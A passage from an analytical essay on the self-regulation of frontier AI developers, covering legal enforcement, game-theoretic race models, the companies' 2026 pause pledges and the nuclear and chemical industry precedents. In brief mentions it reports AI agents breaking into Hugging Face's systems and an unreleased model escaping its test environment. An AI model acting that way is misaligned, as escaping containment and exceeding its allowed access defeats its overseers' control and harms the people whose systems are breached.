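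If a signatory never appointed an auditor, the FTC could argue that the company had publicly committed itself to independent assessment and that customers relied on this. The company could answer that the accord states beliefs, that it sets no deadline, and that customers don't choose a chatbot because of a board committee. That last point would be weaker if the company had mentioned its audits when selling to a bank or a hospital. The FTC would find it much harder to make a case against a company that had appointed a lenient auditor, because the accord doesn't say how good an audit has to be.

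Even if the FTC won, it generally could not fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It would usually obtain an order, and could seek penalties if the company later broke that order. These sanctions are graduated in a sense, but each step can take years. Deception law also applies only to promises a company has made and broken, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less next time.

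The FTC can also pursue unfair practices that break no promise. But its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has argued that unfairness requires proof of a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. If the FTC had to wait for that proof, it would act too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### What followed the incidents of 2026

The summer's break-ins were the first test of these tools. By mid-November, the tools had produced investigations and a lawsuit, but no reported penalty.

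The FTC was already looking into AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that they ask for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the inquiry also covers METR, the evaluator that investigated the attack. The FTC may have good reasons to question METR, but an evaluator that expects a subpoena after every investigation might become less willing to investigate.

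California's attorney general announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16, eighteen weeks after the attack ended, whereas the Valencia court meets weekly. OpenAI may have caused part of the delay. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

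The complaint's cover cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both older than SB 53. SB 53 fits the attack badly because it defines a reportable loss of control narrowly. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state also wants $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

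The size of that last penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000. If it counted each of a million customers whom OpenAI had misled, the total would be $2.5 billion. A company can't easily adjust its behaviour to such an uncertain penalty, and the order to change its practices could matter more than the money.

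Criminal law may not help much. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed out in Senate subcommittee testimony described by Zweifel-Keegan that the main federal law against hacking requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. If AI agents break in and none of their developers wanted them to, it is hard to say who had the intention.

California also has money at stake. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state sued anyway, so such dependence does not rule out enforcement. Seeking a long halt on training would be a harder test, because it could cost the state far more revenue than a fine would.

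### Disputes between developers

The canal cleaners Ostrom described needed someone to decide whether a child counted as a worker. AI developers would face similar questions if they tried to follow common rules, such as whether a safety test counts if the model recognised it as a test, or whether giving 50 business customers early access to a model counts as releasing it.

In other disputes, one developer might accuse another of distilling its model without permission, or of passing a shared safety test only by making the test easier. If one company's agents damaged another's systems, the second company would want compensation. In most of these cases the evidence would be training records and model weights, which no company wants to show a competitor.

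| Forum | What it could settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary courts | Damage, broken contracts, breaches of law | Slow and expensive |
| Private arbitration | Disputes between companies that have agreed to it | Cannot bind outsiders, and may keep dangers secret |
| The signatories' regular meetings under the accord | The meaning of shared standards | Competitors would judge one another |
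| A government testing institute such as CAISI | Technical facts, such as what a model can do | Can test a model but not award damages |
| The European Commission | Whether a developer has met its duties in the EU | Decides between a developer and the law, not between two developers |

None of these is the equivalent of a water court for AI. The accord's meetings come closest, since the participants know the technology and meet regularly, but none of the four layers has a way to hear one company's complaint against another.

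Antitrust law is another obstacle. Crowell & Moring warn that even the promise to meet and set standards may raise antitrust concerns. A private court in which AI companies punished a member for training too fast would look much like a cartel punishing a member for producing too much. Some companies have asked for exemptions to agree on limits, but Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubts their sincerity because they are also asking for more safety regulation.

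A public panel could avoid part of this problem. A legislature could appoint technical experts with no stake in any developer and limit them to narrow safety questions, such as whether a company ran a test it claimed to have run. The panel would examine confidential records itself and publish a short decision within, say, a week. It would have no say over prices or market entry. A court could review its decisions later, but the company would have to comply in the meantime.

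Such a panel could work quickly only if the companies had already agreed on what their rules meant and kept the necessary records. The syndics in Valencia can decide a case on the spot because everyone knows whose turn it was to take water and can inspect the irrigation gate. A panel asked whether a model was too dangerous to release would have no such simple fact to check, and its members might disagree as much as the companies did.

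## Repeated dealings among a few powerful companies

Regulators and courts may act too slowly to stop a dangerous training run, so it matters whether developers have their own reasons to hold back. Only a handful of companies lead the field, and they expect to compete with one another for years. Economists and game theorists have long argued that both conditions make cooperation more likely.

### Why small numbers help

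The argument that small groups cooperate more easily comes from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a very large group, a member who stops contributing keeps everything they would have contributed, loses almost none of the shared benefit, and goes unnoticed. In a small group, each member gets a bigger share of the benefit, and the others can tell when somebody stops.

Suppose a safety measure costs a company 100 and brings benefits worth 400, shared equally by the group. With three members, each gets 133, so a company would gain even if it paid alone. Olson called such groups "privileged". With 100 members, each gets 4 and nobody pays. With five, each gets 80, so no company would pay alone, but each loses 80 whenever another company stops paying, which is enough to make it respond. Olson thought the outcome in such middle-sized groups could go either way, and compared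 them to industries with a few large firms.

Frontier AI has about as few companies as Olson's argument requires, but each gets too small a share of the benefit from reducing catastrophic risk. If nine tenths of a benefit of 400 goes to the public, the five companies divide the remaining 40 and get 8 each, the same as each member of a group of 50 that kept the whole benefit. Olson's argument therefore applies better to protecting the industry's reputation, where the companies bear much of the loss themselves, than to reducing catastrophic risk.

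### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Repetition gives a company something to lose by breaking an agreement. In a single prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the companies meet again, a rival can answer today's breach tomorrow. Suppose two companies decide in every round whether to race or hold back. Game theorists label the four possible payoffs as follows:

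- *T*, the temptation, is what a company gets by racing while the other holds back.
- *R*, the reward, is what each gets if both hold back.
- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets if both race.
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, goes to a company that holds back while the other races.

In a prisoner's dilemma, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Let *w* be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the present one. Suppose both companies follow the same rule, which is to hold back until the other races and then race for ever. A company that always holds back earns

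*R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *w*).

A company that races now earns *T* once and *P* in every later round, which comes to *T* + *wP* / (1 − *w*). Holding back is at least as good if

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) popularized the payoffs *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0. With these payoffs, cooperation can last if the next round counts at least half as much as this one, because the minimum weight is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

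Meeting the condition means only that cooperation can last once it exists. Two companies that each expect the other to race will keep racing, however much they care about the future.

### A game that may end

AI companies can't be sure of another round. One of them might gain a lead so large that the others no longer matter, or a catastrophe might end the competition for everybody. Let *h* be the chance that the game ends after each round and *δ* the weight the company would give the next round if it were certain to come. The weight becomes

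*w* = *δ*(1 − *h*).

With *δ* = 0.9, a 40% chance that the dealings end gives a weight of 0.54, and cooperation survives. At 50%, the weight is 0.45 and cooperation fails. The break-even point is about 44%.

The chance of a decisive lead also makes racing more tempting. If racing for one round brings a 10% chance of a lead worth 50, it adds 5 to *T*, which rises from 5 to 10. The weight must then reach (10 − 3) / (10 − 1), or about 0.78, and cooperation can survive at most about a 14% chance that the dealings end, down from 44%.

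| Chance that the game ends each round | Weight on the next round (*δ* = 0.9) | Can cooperation last if *T* = 5? | Can it last if *T* = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 0.81 | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 0.72 | Yes | No |
| 40% | 0.54 | Yes | No |
| 50% | 0.45 | No | No |

A round lasts as long as the others take to notice a breach and respond. Suppose the figures above are for a year, with a 50% chance that the game ends in that time. If rivals notice a breach only after a year, cooperation fails. If they notice within a month, the weight from one month to the next is 0.45<sup>1/12</sup>, or about 0.94, well above 0.5. Racing for one month would then have to yield about 32, more than ten times the monthly reward for holding back, to be worthwhile. Fast detection can therefore make up for an uncertain future, unless a month's head start is enough to win the whole race.

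The calculation treats a catastrophe like any other ending, but companies might cause one by racing. Suppose their dealings have a 50% chance of ending each round if they race and a 10% chance if they hold back. Holding back is then worth 3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 15.8 and racing about 5.8, so cooperation is easy to sustain. This difference encourages companies to hold back only if they believe that their own racing creates the danger.

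Cooperation is harder to sustain when companies know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a breach in that round, so both companies race in it. They then have nothing to protect in the round before, so they race in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A commenter called Afterimage raises a similar worry on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Afterimage expects Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to keep his word on safety unless superintelligence is only a few months away, because breaking it earlier would lose trust for very little gain.

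### Models of a race

*Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 Oxford paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a one-time contest. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

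When the teams know one another's capability, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. Call the lead *Δ* and the leader's safety level *s*. The runner-up can win by setting its own safety just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then also the value of trying. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It will cut safety and overtake whenever *s* − *Δ* is larger, that is, whenever *s* > *Δ* / *e*. The leader therefore keeps its safety level down to *Δ* / *e*, or to 1 if that is smaller. The chance of disaster follows directly:

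| Leader's advantage (*Δ*) | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |

Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams and greater enmity can each increase the danger. More surprisingly, information about capabilities also increases it, because a team that knows it is behind takes more risks and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its own safety precautions.

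That does not contradict the case for monitoring, because the teams in this model have made no agreement and can use the information only to judge how hard they need to race. In a repeated game, companies can use information about each other's *conduct* to check that promises are being kept. A developer that publishes how capable its models are, but not how carefully it trains them, may add to the danger of racing and get less of the benefit of monitoring.

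Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield answered this kind of pessimism in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They agreed that competing companies may underinvest in safety, which they described as a collective action problem (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). But they also pointed out that law, customers and the companies themselves can change the payoffs. Cooperation becomes more likely if companies trust one another more, gain more from joint restraint (*R*), lose less when a rival cheats (*S*), gain less from cheating (*T*), or fear a general race more (*P*).

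Suppose liability for accidents lowers *T* from 5 to 2 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. If one company holds back, the other now gets 2 by racing and 3 by holding back too. A company that expects its rival to hold back with probability *p* has an expected payoff of 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is more than one half. The companies no longer need to threaten each other, but each still needs to believe that the other will hold back, and joint research or outside inspection could help build that trust.

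Amodei claims that something similar already happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which safe practices attract staff and customers. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to do the same. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that being ahead accelerates the field. He also says the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

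### Two experiments on shared catastrophes

Manfred Milinski and his co-authors tested whether people would pay to avoid a shared loss in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, an average of €20 each, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they all lost their savings with a probability they knew from the start. This probability varied between groups, with ten groups at each level.

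| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Savings if everyone pays €20 | Average savings if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None |

The failures at 10% are easy to understand, because paying nothing left the students better off on average. At 90%, half of the groups failed even though everybody stood to gain from success, the groups were small, and the students could see what the others had paid in earlier rounds. But the students could not talk to each other, and talking made a large difference in the commons games run by Ostrom and her colleagues.

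In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten players negotiate. Players could propose a target and pledge contributions before contributing. Each player could contribute ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each chip contributed paid every player €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. The group could reach 150 if each player contributed 15 chips, at a cost of €6 each, so contributing was worthwhile if the others did their part.

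In one version, the players knew both the threshold and the loss. In another, they knew the threshold, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In these two versions, 18 of the 20 groups avoided the catastrophe. In the other versions, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and most groups contributed fewer than 100 chips, the lowest possible threshold.

Barrett's work on climate treaties predicts this pattern. Between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. Including the €0.05 return, the chip is worth €0.20 to the player who pays €1 for it, but €2 to the group of ten.

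AI developers resemble the players who didn't know the threshold, and neither experiment offered a prize for not cooperating. But the players were strangers who risked a few euros, while developers employ people who know one another and could themselves die in a catastrophe. The results are therefore better evidence of what makes cooperation harder than of how often real companies would fail to cooperate.

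### Promises that depended on rivals

In 2026 several developers slowed down or promised to. If the repeated game explains their conduct, we would expect them to have held back because others did, and to have threatened to stop holding back if others raced.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the race model's prediction that a leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. It is less like the strategy in the repeated game, because the condition concerns how close the rivals are rather than how carefully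 they behave. A rival could not get Anthropic to hold back by holding back itself, unless it also fell behind.

In June, Anthropic's in-house institute made an offer that does fit the repeated game. Felstead reports that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. It argued that a company that paused alone would only change who was in front. In the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, the critic Tech Trenches recalls having called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse. That forecast is reasonable, but a promise that binds only if everyone joins is also the safest first offer to make to rivals one doesn't trust.

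In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, employees of frontier laboratories asked government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Those tools would make a conditional agreement possible, but the request alone does not slow any company down.

In September, Amodei (2026) made both an unconditional and a conditional promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, but limits on the rate of progress would come only through coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. The attack on Hugging Face had helped convince him that pacing was necessary, and he feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to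 12 months.

Other AI leaders replied quickly to Amodei's plan. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman agreed on pacing and made the same promise on evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* saw an attempt to hold China back. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all announced new products or wider access in the first days of October. Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting technical progress, so these announcements don't contradict him, but they do suggest that public agreement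 had required little of the companies so far.

### Pauses that did not

The pauses that took place did not depend on rivals. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. Anthropic wrote the same month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the frontier during this short period to a motor race under a yellow flag, although no formal agreement required anyone to slow down.

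OpenAI paused again after the escape of September 20. The company later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Companies need that information for repeated dealings to sustain cooperation among them.

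On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision. The company wanted better alignment and protection for the model's weights. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that the delay will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January.

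Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up nearly half its lead. The loss is probably smaller, because UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the lost time. It also reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, a shift that is harder to explain as a gesture.

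| 2026 | What the company did or promised | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic will pause only if it has a significant lead | Yes, on how close they are |
| June | Anthropic expects to pause if others verifiably do | Yes, on their conduct |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic suspend some training | No |
| September | Anthropic promises to admit embedded evaluators | No |
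| September | OpenAI promises the same | Not formally, but it was matching Anthropic |
| September | Amodei proposes limits on the rate of progress | Yes, on coordination |
| September | OpenAI pauses its most capable models | No |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | No |
| November | Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | No |

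The companies made their short pauses alone but attached conditions to the long or open-ended ones, as one would expect if each could accept a few weeks' delay but not the loss of its competitive position. The clearest case of one company following another is OpenAI's promise on evaluators, which slows development much less than a pause does. No company is known to have resumed training because a rival broke a commitment. The events of 2026 are therefore weak evidence for the repeated-game explanation. Most of them are explained well enough by the companies' own fears of another escape, lawsuits, or theft of their model weights.

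In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter RogerDearnaley uses rough figures to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly and only a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping alone lowers the chance from 80% to 60%. The arithmetic is right, but a rival that trusts itself more than it trusts Anthropic can swap the two figures to defend its own refusal to stop. Both would then race, even if they agreed that slowing down together would raise the chance to 90%.

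### Could a rival tell that Anthropic had paused?

Conditional restraint requires others to see the restraint. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and was moving to the next stage as usual. Anthropic's October share prospectus offers some support for the company's account. In it, the company said it had delayed pretraining "for more than a month" and warned that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, a false statement there would carry legal risk.

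The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because it exempts safety and security work, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. An evaluator inside the company could help with both problems. Rivals would then need to trust the evaluator, which is easier than trusting Anthropic.

Investors do not seem to have punished the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. An index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy, so nobody can say how much of the rise was a reward for caution.

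OpenAI made itself visible in a different way, by starting to publish the perplexity of its models, which measures how well a model predicts text, and proposing it as a basis for common limits. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published a few hours after Amodei's essay, also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief scientist admitting that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Mowshowitz welcomes the publication but notes that perplexity covers only pretraining, and that differences in data and in how models divide up text make companies hard to compare. On its own, perplexity is also the kind of information that is dangerous in the race model, because it shows how close the companies are to each other but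 not how careful they are. It would become useful to a pact if the companies agreed on what each had to do when its models passed a certain level.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed such a pact, which Felstead describes. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. They resume once somebody has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme gives companies a definite line, much as Barrett and Dannenberg gave some of their players, although the line marks a test result and not the point where catastrophe would actually occur. It also shortens the round, since each developer learns of a problem when it arises instead of months later. Two obstacles are competition law and developers keeping bad results to themselves.

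Amodei now wants a law to require what the companies have not agreed to among themselves. Tech Trenches reports that he would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself. A company that waited 90 days could lose most of a few months' lead to a rival that didn't wait. If every American developer had to wait equally long, their order would stay roughly the same, and the main pressure to break the rule would come from competition from developers abroad.

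## What nuclear and chemical self-regulation achieved

American nuclear utilities and chemical manufacturers have each tried to regulate themselves after a disaster. They are the closest precedents for frontier AI, because their technology can kill people outside the company and because one company's accident can turn the public against the whole industry.

### Three Mile Island and INPO

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted, although little radiation escaped. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The staff there stopped the leak in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

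Before the year ended, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a commercial reactor in the United States joined. Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power for all of them.

Suppose there are 70 reactors, each with a 0.1% chance of such an accident each year. A utility with one reactor could make it perfectly safe and still face a yearly chance of 1 − 0.999<sup>69</sup>, or about 6.7%, that an accident at another reactor would ruin the utility. This gives it a selfish reason to pay for inspections of the other 69. The utilities' common resource was the public's willingness to tolerate nuclear power, and an accident at any of them could use it up.

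The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, lists INPO's four main programmes as inspections, training and accreditation, the analysis and exchange of information about incidents, and direct help to plants. INPO's members elect its board, which consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of utilities when another NRC document was written.

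Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends time at each plant watching people work, then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO withholds the grades from the public but shares them with the other utilities' chief executives, who must attend a meeting about the inspections, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The head of one large utility told the journal that he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear reactors, but knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

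INPO also collects incident reports, works out which ones matter to other plants and sends them recommendations. Its inspectors later check whether the plants have acted on these. The operators at Three Mile Island had needed this kind of warning about the valve.

Poor grades can be expensive as well as embarrassing, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums. The commentator Jack Devanney thinks it would be nearly impossible to insure an American plant outside INPO. He traces INPO's strength to the Price-Anderson Act, under which all reactor owners contribute if one accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. But in 1979 each owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor, far less than the reactor was worth, so fear of being shut down was probably the stronger motive at first.

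INPO had the authority of the regulator, the NRC, behind it. INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. That backing mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticised for years with little result. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the utility a damning letter about its management, and the utility's top executives soon left.

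### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. This measures reliability, but reactors that run steadily also have fewer emergency shutdowns.

The accident record also suggests that US nuclear plants have very probably become safer since INPO was founded. Before INPO, the United States had one accident on the scale of Three Mile Island in very roughly 500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). It has since had none in about 4,500. The old rate would have produced nine on average, and the chance of none would be *e*<sup>−9</sup>, or about 0.01%. One accident is a poor basis for estimating the old rate, but even if the true rate was only one in 1,500 reactor-years, the chance of none would be about 5%.

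INPO's share of the improvement is much harder to determine. Every operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside it for comparison. After the accident, the NRC also demanded better training and control rooms and stationed more inspectors at plants. Later, the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked deregulation and mergers to a 10% rise in plants' operating performance.

In ANS's interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gave most of the credit to the utilities' own teams. Rees considered INPO highly successful, but a detailed case study can't separate INPO's effect from everything else that changed. NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) doesn't provide an independent verdict either, because the NRC and INPO wrote it together.

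INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the corrosion in time. In 2004, INPO published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, a guide to the attitudes and habits that keep a plant safe.

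### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found such codes only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

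The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required all of its roughly 180 member firms to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 practices. The codes required a company to have a programme for reducing waste, for instance, but did not specify how much waste to cut. A firm could meet this requirement by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices.

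Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but through the 1990s it never did.

### What King and Lenox found

The United States requires factories to report their toxic chemical emissions, which let researchers test Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms took part in the programme, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

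First, King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the size of spill that requires emergency action under federal rules. That threshold is one pound for the most dangerous chemicals and 5,000 pounds for the mildest, so a pound of the most dangerous counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest.

Next, they estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would be expected to emit each year. If the estimate is 1,000 weighted units, a plant that emits 1,300 is doing worse than expected and one that emits 800 is doing better. They put the differences between actual and expected emissions on a common scale, averaged them across each firm's plants and measured how the average changed from year to year.

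Members were dirtier than comparable non-members to begin with, and they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method that compared each firm with itself over time. That method relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so its result was weak evidence either way. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

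The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so the association could point to real progress. But improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more thoroughly, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

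Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems that such programmes face:

- **Adverse selection.** Companies with poor records have the most to gain from a respectable label, so they join.
- **Moral hazard.** Once inside, a company can put in less effort if nobody checks.
- **Free riding.** A company can enjoy the industry's better reputation while others pay for it.

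These problems make each other worse. If careful and careless companies carry the same label, customers and neighbours find it harder to tell them apart, so the careful ones are rewarded less.

### Fewer accidents, but not less pollution

The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later studied Responsible Care from 1988 to 2001, using methods meant to correct for firms choosing whether to join. They estimated that the program raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by about 16% but reduced accidents there by about 69%, or three a year for every 100 plants. The accident estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators led firms to join but did not itself make their plants safer.

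If both results are right, the difference may come from who is harmed. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so the company has good reason to use what it learns from other members about preventing one. Pollution mostly harms other people, so the company has less reason to act on what it learns. Information can be enough when a company already wants to avoid the harm, but it doesn't make a company want to.

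The association's reply to Lenox, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), mentions a new management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. The association later required members to have outside auditors certify their whole management system. The estimates above all predate that requirement, so they can't show whether certification reduced pollution. An auditor can also confirm that a company has a system for managing waste without showing that the waste has fallen.

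In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King claims some influence on the reform, citing a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme. He adds that effective programmes tend to have outside pressure, impartial checks and a forum where members can change the rules.

### The two programmes on Ostrom's principles

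| Principle | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries | Every operator of a commercial reactor | About a tenth of firms, with a third of the plants |
| 2. Fitting rules, fair shares | Standards for one kind of plant; insurance costs reflect performance | Each firm sets its own targets; all share the same label |
| 3. A say in the rules | Members elect the board | Members design and approve the codes |
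| 4. Monitoring | Inspections with staff from other utilities | Firms assess themselves |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Poor grade, embarrassment before other executives, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | Offers of help and gentle pressure; expulsion possible but unused |
| 6. Settling disputes | Regular meetings of executives; the NRC can decide | Meetings and negotiation, with nobody to decide |
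| 7. Right to organise | The NRC works with INPO but keeps its own powers | Government allows it, but antitrust law limits penalties |
| 8. Layers | Utility, INPO, NRC and a world association | Company, national association and international council |

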